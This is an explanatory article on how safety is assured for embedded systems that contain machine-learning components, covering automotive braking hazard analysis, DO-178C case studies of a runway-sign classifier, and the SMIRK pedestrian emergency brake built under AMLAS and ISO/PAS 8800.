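# Safety assurance methods for machine-learning components in embedded systems

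## How embedded software is shown to be safe, and what a trained network changes

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to perform a fixed function under limits of memory, power and time, such as the controller for a car's antilock brakes or an airliner's flight-control computer. If a fault could injure people, the system's makers must give reasons to believe it is acceptably safe before anyone depends on it. Engineers call this work safety assurance, and they developed its methods for software that people specify and write. Aircraft, cars and other machines increasingly also contain machine-learning (ML) components, which get their function from training on data. Most of these are neural networks that developers stop training before deployment.

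Engineers often present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach, in which every safety claim needs supporting evidence and reasoning. For conventional software, much of that evidence comes from tracing hazards on the road or in the air to the instructions in the computer.

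### From a braking hazard to tested code

In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) worked out the upper half of such a chain for a car's ordinary hydraulic brake and its usual electronic functions. These functions are antilock braking, which eases the pressure at a wheel about to lock; traction control, which stops driven wheels from spinning; and stability control, which brakes individual wheels to correct the car's heading. The assessment, done for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, followed ISO 26262, the car industry's voluntary standard for functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electronics.

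The work starts with hazard analysis. The analysts took each command that the brake controller or the driver can give and asked when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or hold it too long. They found 159 unsafe control actions. In one of them, the controller correctly relieves the pressure at a slipping wheel but keeps relieving it after the wheel has regained its grip, so the car brakes too little. The analysts then merged these results with those of another hazard study and arrived at nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended braking and insufficient braking.

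They then gave each hazard an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development must be. Cars have Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A are classed as QM and need only ordinary quality management. The level depends on the severity of the likely injuries (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, called exposure (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The lookup table in ISO 26262 is equivalent to adding these three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 km/h scores S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. An unintended swerve during an evasive manoeuvre at higher speed also scores S3 and C3, but such manoeuvres are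 uncommon enough to score E2, which gives ASIL B. Each hazard takes the highest level it receives in any driving situation. Unintended braking and insufficient braking were both rated D.

The analysts derived eight safety goals from the nine hazards, kept the hazards' integrity levels, and examined the components for anything that could violate the goals. Pressure at a wheel could keep falling, for example, because the control algorithm repeats its last command when no new wheel-speed reading arrives. One of the study's 198 requirements addresses this by having the controller check the sensor readings that the antilock function uses. If a fault prevents that check, the controller must switch the function off within a time the manufacturer specifies and light an amber warning. Becker and colleagues give 150 to 250 milliseconds as a typical limit. Another requirement is that a loss of the electronics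 must not disturb the mechanical path between pedal and brakes.

Their study ends before design. In model-based design, engineers then express the requirement as a diagram, equations or a state machine that a computer can run. People create this model by hand, whereas in machine learning "model" means the trained network. MathWorks, which makes the modelling tool Simulink, describes the model as "an executable specification" that is used throughout development. For the antilock rule, it might contain a timer that restarts with every wheel-speed message, and two states, "antilock available" and "antilock off, lamp lit", with a transition between them when the timer passes its limit. Engineers can run the model on a desk computer long before any brake hardware exists. A code generator then translates it into source code, often in C.

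Engineers test the software in stages, each closer to the real machine. They run the compiled code on the development computer (software-in-the-loop), then on the type of processor the car will carry (processor-in-the-loop), and then in the controller itself, connected to a real-time simulation of the vehicle (hardware-in-the-loop). They also do back-to-back testing, which MathWorks' *How to Perform Back-to-Back Testing in Simulink* explains. They run the same tests on the diagram and the generated code, and the outputs should be numerically equivalent.

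The usual diagram of this process is a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to increasingly specific ones, the code is at the bottom, and the right arm runs up through integration and testing. Verification checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system for its purpose. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) adds that different vendors often supply different parts of the V, and that each depends on precise specifications where the parts meet.

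Traceability makes the chain persuasive. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describes the rule for airborne software, which requires links in both directions between requirements and code so that engineers can justify every embedded line. Following the links from requirement to design element to code shows that no requirement was left out, and following them back shows that nothing extra was added. An assessor can pick a line at random and trace it to the requirement it implements.

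Generated code puts a tool in the middle of that chain, and an error in the tool could break the chain unnoticed. Aviation addresses this most explicitly, through tool qualification. Military Embedded Systems' *Building trust in a model-based automatic code generator* explains that a generator used for a subsystem whose failure could be catastrophic needs TQL-1, the highest tool qualification level, because it could insert an error into the aircraft. Ansys sells one such generator with its qualification evidence. AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016) assigns verification of the translation to the vendor, but the user still has to show that the tool's stated requirements suit the project.

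The alternative is to check the generated code. MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector* describes a program that compares this code with the source diagram and reports the links in both directions. MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector and Polyspace Qualified under DO-330* puts the program at the lower level TQL-4, which makes sense because a checker can miss an error but cannot add one to the aircraft. To use it, engineers must keep to a restricted subset of the modelling language. All of these accounts come from toolmakers or the trade press, so they are better evidence of what the rules require than of how well the tools perform.

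Each field has its own standards and its own name for integrity levels.

| Field | Integrity level | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Development assurance level (DAL) | ARP4754A, DO-178C, DO-254, DO-330, DO-331 |
| Road vehicles | ASIL | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Industrial equipment | Safety integrity level (SIL) | IEC 61508 |
| Railways | SIL | EN 50128 |

ISO/PAS 8800 was published in 2024. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), it fills a gap in how the two older road-vehicle standards cover AI.

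### What model-based design leaves open

If a diagram is wrong, a qualified code generator reproduces the error in the code. Becker and colleagues listed 722 causes that could lead to an unsafe braking command. They classified 51 as software errors, such as an inadequate control algorithm, and another 77 as incomplete or incorrect process models and calibrations. Correct code generation does not remove any of these causes when the mistake is already in the diagram.

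Requirements can be wrong too, and so can the judgements behind them. When the two analysts rated the controllability of unintended propulsion in a high-speed scenario, one chose C2 and the other C3, a difference that normally shifts the result by one integrity level. ISO 21448 covers a kind of hazard that ISO 26262 leaves aside, in which nothing malfunctions but the design does the wrong thing in a situation its engineers did not foresee.

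The chain also does not yield a failure rate for software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation engineers set a numerical limit on how often hardware may fail, but the guidelines for software by design do not use failure probabilities. Engineers instead assign software a development assurance level, which prescribes how rigorously mistakes must be found and corrected. Pai expects ML components to need both a numerical failure limit and an assurance level.

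A controller also needs security, which is separate from safety because it deals with people who mean harm rather than with broken wires or design mistakes. To protect the car while it drives, the braking study requires the controller to prevent unauthorized access to its calculations and command path. If someone gets in anyway, the controller must shut down the electronic functions and leave the driver with mechanical brakes.

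### A pedestrian detector in the diagram

The braking diagram has a box for other vehicle systems that may request braking, such as automatic emergency braking. Suppose that engineers put a pedestrian detector in that box, consisting of a camera, a neural network and some ordinary code that requests braking when someone is in the way. The hazard analysis works much as before. The US Federal Transit Administration (FTA, 2020) applied the same ISO 26262 risk assessment to object detection and automatic emergency braking for buses. But the braking study left out two issues that are central for a detector. It excluded faults inside the systems that request braking, and it did not include visibility in its driving situations because it assumed that braking had already begun.

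The network's developers begin with a dataset, here a large collection of road images. People label the images with the answers the network should give, in this case by drawing a box around each pedestrian. The network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. The developers keep some of the data back, partly for tuning and partly for a final test. For safety-critical uses, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also calls for independent testers. The developers then freeze the weights. Running the frozen network on new images is called inference. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe the change as a move from deduction to induction, in which a program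 generates the rules from examples instead of people writing them down.

Pai distinguishes the learned function from the component that contains it. The learned function maps an input, such as an image, to an output. The component also includes the hardware and the code that prepares the image and interprets the result, for instance by requiring detections in several frames before requesting braking. Engineers can specify, draw, trace and test that surrounding code exactly as they would the antilock timer, but they cannot treat the learned function the same way.

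For that function the stated use becomes an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as weather, speed, place and light. An ODD might be freeways only, by day and in good weather. Pai wants it to say as well how often each kind of input occurs, because the probability of failure depends on it:

Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x in the domain; 1(x) equals 1 where the network's answer is wrong and 0 where it is right, and Pr(x) is the probability of meeting that input. For example, a hypothetical detector errs on one frame in 10,000 by day and one in 100 by night. With the same weights, it fails on about 0.1 per cent of frames in a car that does a tenth of its driving in the dark, and on about 0.5 per cent in a car that does half.

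### Data, features and repeatability

Nobody can write down every way a pedestrian may look, so the National Academies treat a learned component's training examples as its specification. They add that this specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two known cases should get an answer between theirs. A missing or misplaced bounding box in the labels has the same effect as a wrong requirement.

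Anyone who can alter the training data can therefore alter the function. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or labels so that the trained network misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Tambon and colleagues left security out of their review because it is an issue for all systems. That is reasonable for break-ins to a controller but less so for attacks through the data, because securing a car's command path does not protect against training images that were altered before the car was built.

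An engineer can say why the antilock timer is in the diagram, but no one can say which requirement an individual weight in a trained network fulfils. Vidot and colleagues conclude that tracing can therefore no longer show that the implementation is complete, and that the usual activities cannot rule out unintended behaviour. A network can have such behaviour and still test well. The National Academies cite a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its score stays high as long as the test photographs of bears also contain snow. Their remedy is to deliberately change backgrounds and other irrelevant details and see whether the answer changes. This can expose a false cue, but only if someone thought to vary it.

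People also call neural networks "non-deterministic", but the term is too broad. *Correctness, confidence, and context* cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The National Academies want to modify the V-model rather than abandon it, and others have proposed a W-shaped version. Pai points out that a frozen network, taken as a mathematical function, is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer, right or wrong. Statistics are needed because it is uncertain which images the network will encounter on the road and how many of them it will get wrong.

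The term "nondeterminism" also covers other problems, which call for different evidence. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, because training usually involves random choices, so developers need records that link the tested network to the installed one. The same weights can give slightly different outputs on different processors, which may round numbers differently, so developers need to compare outputs from the training computer and the target processor. A correct answer can also arrive too late for the brakes, so they need timing measurements from the car's own hardware. Finally, a camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice, so a detector may find a person standing still in one frame and miss them in the next, even if the network always gives the same output for the same image.

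## A runway-sign classifier judged by existing software rules

Signs beside an airport's taxiways tell pilots where they are and where they must stop. They are red for mandatory instructions and yellow for information. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a prototype network to find these signs in camera images, as part of a hypothetical aircraft system. They wanted to know whether a developer could satisfy DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, without waiting for new rules on machine learning.

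The software shrinks each image to 128 by 128 pixels. The network, a version of the widely used object detector YOLOv2, then draws a box around each sign and classifies it as mandatory or informational. Conventional character-recognition software reads the text inside the box. The system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, in normal light and clear visibility. The network must process each image within 100 milliseconds and find more than 95 per cent of the signs. The researchers chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily, which is harmless in a demonstration but means that the 95 per cent target is not based on a hazard analysis.

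DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The same network could fall under several levels, depending on its use. As a pilot's aid that reads signs aloud, it needs only level D, because the pilot can still see the signs without it. As a safety monitor that warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if they do not react, it needs level C. On an aircraft that taxies itself, it needs level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft. The level determines how much evidence the developer must provide, but it does not measure the quality of the network, whose weights are identical in all three cases.

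### Putting a network where the diagram used to be

DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. DO-331, its supplement for model-based design, allows an executable diagram to serve as the low-level requirements. In the workflow described in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), the trained network serves as the low-level requirements instead. The network is trained earlier, during system design, and the software team turns the finished network into code.

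The comparison has some merit because a network, like a diagram, consists of exact arithmetic that engineers can run on a desk computer before any aircraft hardware exists. But they cannot review the weights as they would a diagram. Dmitriev and colleagues accept the loss of traceability, which does not matter at level D because the objectives for low-level requirements apply only from level C upwards.

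Whether the network can pass at level D therefore depends on how the developer classifies its weights. DO-178C also has a category for parameter files, which change what software does without changing its code, and a table of weights closely resembles one. But the standard requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider that impossible for a large network, so they treat the weights as low-level requirements, which allows them to pass at that level. This choice has a precedent in model-based practice, but an assessor could reasonably ask for more justification.

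### What carries over at level D

The existing rules for planning, configuration control, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority apply unchanged. Configuration control means identifying every item, recording its versions and controlling changes, and it works for images as well as for code. The only difficulty is the space the images take up, so in later work on the same system the team used a tool that keeps them on a server while the usual version-control system tracks small text files that point to them.

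Conventional software reviews still work for anything written in words, so colleagues checked the textual requirements for accuracy and consistency in the usual way. The researchers also counted the training images as part of the high-level requirements, which is a reinterpretation. Colleagues could review the images too because there were so few. The researchers generated about 1,000 in a flight simulator, using four airports in varied weather and at different times of day, and kept 500.

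Tests against requirements take the same form as they do for conventional software. The researchers set aside 30 per cent of the simulated images and sorted their test images into folders named after the requirements they covered. A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the box overlapped the true one by more than half. Robustness tests added dark and murky scenes and objects that had writing on them but were not signs. The network passed these tests if it reported nothing or correctly detected a sign that was present.

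A conventional test of the antilock timer has one right answer, but this network can pass with up to 5 per cent of its answers wrong. The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal. The case study calls its measure "precision" but calculates what most people in the field call recall, the share of real signs that the network found. False alarms on ordinary images do not lower that score, so only the robustness images without signs would expose a network that reported signs everywhere.

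The set of real images was also too small to confirm the 95 per cent requirement. To check that the network worked outside the simulator, Dmitriev and colleagues labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99 per cent on the real and simulated test images combined. But even if the real frames were independent samples of what the aircraft would encounter, 50 correct answers out of 50 would leave a true error rate of up to 5.8 per cent plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The researchers say they wanted to demonstrate the method rather than test exhaustively.

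Repeating a test can also weaken the evidence for a trained network. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the validation images used for tuning. The researchers studied the failures, found too few training images for some conditions and badly placed boxes in the labels, corrected both and tested again. This is good practice with hand-written software, because rerunning a failed test shows whether the repair worked. But if the same images stay in a trained network's test set, the developers are choosing training data to suit those images, so the final score will tend to overstate the network's performance.

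The case study lists eleven development and verification objectives for level D and excludes three: the software architecture, producing and loading the executable code, and checking that the code suits the aircraft's computer. The researchers ran their tests on a PC and argued that the remaining work is no different for a network. Their conclusion that a developer can meet every level D objective therefore relies partly on work they did not do but expect to be routine.

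### Full code coverage from one input

From level C upwards, DO-178C also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. It is meant to find code that no requirement accounts for. If every requirement has been tested but no test has run the line that switches off the antilock function, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

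The code for a small neural network can be as short as this:

```
for each neuron:
    total = 0
    for each input to the neuron:
        total = total + weight × input
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
```

Suppose the network has two inputs, two middle neurons and one output neuron. The middle neurons have weights (3, −1) and (1, −2), and the output neuron has weights (2, 5). For the input (1, 2), the first middle neuron gives 3 − 2 = 1 and the second gives 1 − 4 = −3, which the last line resets to 0. The output is 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2. This single test runs every line and takes the only decision both ways, so it achieves 100 per cent statement coverage and 100 per cent decision coverage, which is the stricter measure.

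If the output weight 5 is changed to −500, the same test still gives 2 with perfect coverage, because the changed weight multiplies a zero. But for the input (2, 0.5), the original network gives 2 × 5.5 + 5 × 1 = 16, while the altered one computes −489 and resets it to 0. If a positive output means "sign present", the altered network has missed a sign. Coverage could not reveal this because it counts lines of code, and everything the network learned is in the weights.

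A network with millions of weights can use the same few loops of code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment with the testing tool DeepXplore in which one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code. In slides from 2023, Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, says that full coverage of a network cannot reveal unintended behaviour or insufficient data. Meeting the coverage objective can therefore take almost no effort and give an assessor almost no information. Researchers have proposed alternative measures based on which neurons the tests activate, but Dmitriev and colleagues say in the case study that these still need analysis before anyone can assign them to assurance levels.

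### Two networks for level C

The team's follow-up, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023), addresses level C by adding a second network and a monitor that compares the two. The design relies on the established aviation principle that two sufficiently different components, each developed to level D, can together support a level C function if a monitor blocks the output when they disagree.

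The team made the two networks different in several ways. The existing YOLOv2 network runs in MATLAB, finds signs in a single pass, and was trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The new one, a Faster R-CNN, runs in Python, proposes regions that might contain a sign before classifying them, and was trained on images from another simulator, X-Plane. Different people developed the two networks, and the team kept the datasets in separate repositories so that images could not leak from one to the other. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the team did not install the networks on aircraft computers.

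Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 additional objectives for level C and count 14 as met directly. They count another four, on testing the executable code, as covered by tests of the networks before conversion to aircraft code. They use the two-network architecture to justify the remaining five, but in their table they cite it for only four: identifying requirements that the design itself adds, tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones, test coverage of the low-level requirements, and statement coverage. For the fifth, which concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control, they recommend conventional analysis in the table, but the study did not include it.

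The researchers linked images to written data requirements to replace some of the lost traceability. Each image carries tags for airport, weather, time of day, distance, camera height and sideways offset, and a tool counts the images for each tag. In the published example, 156 images are tagged as morning and 48 as snow. These counts show where data are thin, which is an improvement over an untagged dataset, but they do not show whether conditions occur together in the same image. The tags allow 1,296 combinations and the example contains 552 images, so more than half of the combinations must be missing.

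The links also do not make up for gaps in the data requirements they trace to. The level C study keeps the earlier operational requirement to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, but its data requirements cover only distances from 10 to 16 metres. Every image can have a correct tag, and every tag enough images, while most of the required range goes untested. This matters for a braking aid because the aircraft keeps moving while the pilot reacts. In a NASA example of a similar system, Pai assumes a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots and a pilot reaction time of three seconds, during which the aircraft travels 46 metres.

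### When both networks are wrong

The monitor passes on the YOLOv2 output only if both networks report the same class and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, with a threshold of 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can be offset by about half their width and still pass. Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold from the distribution of overlaps in their test data, so that the system would remain available more than 95 per cent of the time. They report a standard deviation of 0.54 for the overlaps, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1; the curve they fitted gives 0.15. Availability is a reasonable goal, but choosing the threshold this way does not show how many wrong outputs get through.

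That depends on how often the networks make the same mistake. Suppose each misclassifies one sign in 100. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about one sign in 10,000. If each network also misclassifies half of the signs the other gets wrong, both will be wrong about one sign in 200, which is fifty times as often. Because there are only two classes, two wrong answers about a sign always agree, so the monitor will pass them if the boxes match.

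Requiring both networks to report a sign protects against false information but increases missed signs, because the monitor withholds the detection when either network misses the sign. If each network independently misses one sign in 100, the pair misses about two in 100. A missing warning may be the worse failure for the safety monitor, which is meant to warn a distracted crew. The level C argument needs to account for both effects.

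Engineers had reason to doubt independence long before they used neural networks this way. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. They ran the programs on a million test inputs and found that several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which can happen when separate authors make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

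Networks have additional ways to fail together. Dmitriev and colleagues identify a shared dataset as an important source of common errors, so they used two simulators. But the images from both had to meet the same data requirements, which specified three airports and a narrow range of distances. If those requirements omit something that occurs at real airports, neither network will have trained on it. Small, dim or half-hidden signs are also likely to be hard for detectors of any architecture. The study reports no rate of coincident errors, and its data could hardly have supplied one, since the Faster R-CNN scored 100 per cent average precision on its test set. Different architectures and training data are good reasons to expect fewer common errors, but a developer would have to measure how many fewer, using images difficult enough to make both networks fail.

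The same question arises within a single network. Pai's system processes 12 successive images of a sign before the aircraft gets too close, and ordinary code confirms a detection once enough of the images contain one. From the safety assessment, he derives a limit of two missed signs in 10,000. If one detection were enough and errors in successive images were independent, a network that missed the sign in 49 per cent of images would meet the limit. If the network instead missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, it could miss only 0.02 per cent. Successive images of a faded sign look much alike, so a frozen network that gets one wrong will often get the next wrong too. A requirement such as "95 per cent of signs" is of little use until someone has measured how strongly errors in successive images depend on each other.

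### How far existing rules can go

The best argument for using existing rules is that the classifier only assists a trained pilot, who is still looking out of the window if it fails. DO-178C requires little at level D, and even conventional software at that level needs neither low-level traceability nor structural coverage. Requiring them only for networks would hold a minor function to a stricter standard because of how it was built. Assessors also have experience with the existing rules, while a new standard takes years to develop. Proposals for a lighter process include *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), which suggests an "assurance profile" for ML systems, comparable to a nutrition label. The argument for existing rules is persuasive at level D, provided that the developer tests on far more than 50 real images.

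The case for dedicated rules is that existing standards may not achieve their purpose when applied to ML. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that even where these standards are applicable, following them may not fulfil the intent of certification. For example, a developer can report 100 per cent statement coverage without telling the assessor anything useful. The standards also lack objectives for important aspects of a network, such as whether the dataset represents the place where the aircraft will operate. Dmitriev and colleagues had to add those checks themselves, and another applicant using the same standards might not.

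Carmakers faced the same problem with ISO 26262. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salay and colleagues analysed the standard and proposed changes to accommodate machine learning. Guidance written since then for ML components now covers much of what those changes were meant to address. It includes ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns an ML component. AMLAS takes developers from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and requires an argument with evidence at each stage.

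Under AMLAS, developers assess whether data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. These criteria reveal the weak points in the runway-sign data. Relevant data would come from the type of camera the aircraft will carry, but the study used simulated images. Complete data would cover the whole 75 metres. A developer working only from DO-178C could check the same things during a requirements review, but the coverage objectives would not prompt them to.

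*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), NASA's main contribution, lists what an applicant should be able to show, including valid requirements and data, reasons for the choice of network and training algorithm, and performance measured during development, after development and again after conversion to executable code. It was written to help the US aviation regulator and the industry prepare their own guidance. Dedicated guidance still has to specify how much of this evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality, which the paper explicitly leaves open.

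*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) assigns level C to a network that detects runways during landing and limits its failures to one in 10,000 approaches. The developers narrow the task by training on every runway that the aircraft will use, which they call healthy overfitting. Showing that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would still take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Few developers will have that many recordings, so they would need to combine tests with other evidence, and the rules would need to define what evidence is acceptable.

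In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), ED-324, the aviation standard being prepared for machine learning, is meant to build extensively on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) describe both the draft standard and the guidance from the European regulator EASA as currently limited to major and minor failures, which correspond to levels C and D. An aircraft that taxies itself by reading the signs needs level B or A, and Dmitriev and colleagues left that version for future work.

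## A pedestrian emergency brake whose dataset acts as its specification

The runway-sign team had to devise its own checks on data. AMLAS, a method developed by researchers at the University of York, requires such checks. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to an emergency brake called SMIRK. They published the software, the images and the whole safety case for its ML component. They believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers, though the developers gave them a workshop.

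SMIRK is designed to help drivers on country roads by braking for pedestrians. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against putting it in a real car. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary code calculates how soon the car would hit them. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

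The team kept SMIRK's ODD very small so that they could finish a complete safety case. It consists of a single-lane rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the case needed all 34 of the documents, datasets and test results that AMLAS prescribes. AMLAS has six stages, and the first defines what the component does and where.

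### Safety requirements

The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The top-level requirement is therefore that SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

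Borg and colleagues turned this into two requirements for the ML component. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. They then added numerical limits. For example, the component must identify 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres. It must also work for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose. SMIRK does not have to recognise people who are sitting or lying down, including someone who has fallen in the road.

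The team took the 93 per cent target from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from the hazard analysis, and confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could achieve it. The experiment shows that the target is feasible, but not that a brake meeting it would be safe enough.

### Requirements for the data

The team wrote 20 data requirements, which fall under the four AMLAS criteria of relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. They also made a table linking the data requirements to the safety requirements they support. An assessor can follow these links much as in conventional software, except that the links lead to sets of images instead of lines of code.

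Relevant images resemble what the component will receive in use. SMIRK's images had to show a road from the position of the car's own camera, and the team confirmed this by reviewing the scripts that generated them. Relevance is harder to establish for real images. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a traffic-sign detector for British roads that learns from about 52,000 images taken in Germany. The images come from a different camera than the target vehicle's, but he accepts it because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. He also has the developers remove signs that do not apply in Britain. This makes the remaining images relevant but does not add the British signs that are absent from German roads.

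A complete dataset covers the whole ODD. SMIRK's dataset had to include every type of pedestrian in the simulator's catalogue, seen from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The team simulated eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and position. They added 100 scenarios in which a plain shape, such as a cone or a cube, crossed the road.

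This systematic grid is possible only because the ODD is so small. Hawkins lists six conditions for traffic signs: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes of sign under every combination would take 74,304 images, more than the entire dataset. Some combinations are impossible, but developers still need to decide which of the others matter most. In Hawkins's example, the developers found too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones, made partly with generative AI, and checked a random sample for realism.

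Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. Children make up 12.5 per cent of the pedestrians in SMIRK's data, men 50 per cent and women 37.5 per cent. The team started from the proportions among pedestrians killed in Sweden and increased the share of women to reduce possible bias. Hawkins requires equal numbers of every sign, but signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife were too rare, so the developers merged them into one class. This balanced the counts, but the network cannot tell one wildlife warning from another.

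Accuracy concerns the labels. In SMIRK's data, a box had to contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary in any dimension. The simulator provided each figure's exact position, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. Even with exact labels, a sensible detection in one image counted as wrong. The correct box was much taller, probably because of a single visible pixel of the pedestrian. Real images usually need human labellers, who make mistakes. Hawkins has them trained to mark partly hidden signs and has someone check random samples of their work.

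Developers must also keep training and test data apart. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes two common errors: putting neighbouring frames of one video into different sets, and collecting both sets on the same streets. It cites research in which the scores of mapping networks dropped significantly when the test roads were not in the training data.

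SMIRK's team separated the data by human figure. The development set contained two men and a woman, all in casual or business clothes. A second woman and a third man appeared only in the developers' own tests. The final verification set contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom the network had seen before. This is a demanding test of whether a network can recognise new people, although the road and fields were the same throughout. Engineers who had not worked on the network ran the final tests.

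The separation also left the training data without any children or construction workers, even though the dataset as a whole satisfies the requirement to include every type of pedestrian. A data requirement therefore has to specify which part of the dataset it applies to.

### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, makes dataset development a formal process with its own V-model. On the left arm of the V, developers write the dataset requirements, design the dataset, and collect and label the data. On the right arm, they verify that the dataset meets its requirements and validate that it suits the intended use. They then maintain the dataset for as long as the system is in service, because roads, vehicles and clothing change. The guide to the standard by Abbaspour and colleagues gives an industry supplier's view, because they work for Qualcomm, which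 supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers.

For the pedestrian brake, design would mean deciding which scenes to film and which to simulate. Verification could include counting the images of children at each distance. Validation would mean checking whether a network developed with those images works in realistic traffic. The standard also requires traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements, as in SMIRK's table.

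Developers must also analyse the dataset for hazards, much as the braking study did for commands. One method uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For pedestrian images, developers might use these to identify problems such as no night-time images, too few images of children, or boxes in the wrong place. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a failure, such as a missed pedestrian, to possible causes in the data. Developers must specify how to prevent each weakness or reduce its effect. These analyses address accidental faults. Deliberate corruption requires additional defences because an attacker can design changes to pass ordinary checks.

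A dataset requirement can be easy to verify but provide little evidence of safety. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of requiring at least 10,000 annotated images, and test this requirement with 9,999 images, which fail, and 10,000, which pass. This is standard boundary testing, but they do not explain why 10,000 images would be enough. The images could all show the same street at noon. A more useful requirement would specify how many different people, places and conditions the images must include, and link those numbers to the system's tolerable failure rate.

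### A missing case in the data

SMIRK's data requirements call for pedestrians who are standing still, but its dataset has none. The scripts move every figure at 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, and the verification results classify all 202,712 images of pedestrians as either walking or running. Borg and colleagues consider the requirement satisfied because the boxes around the pedestrians vary in shape, which indicates different arm and leg movements. Their checks did not expose the gap, but counting the images by speed would have.

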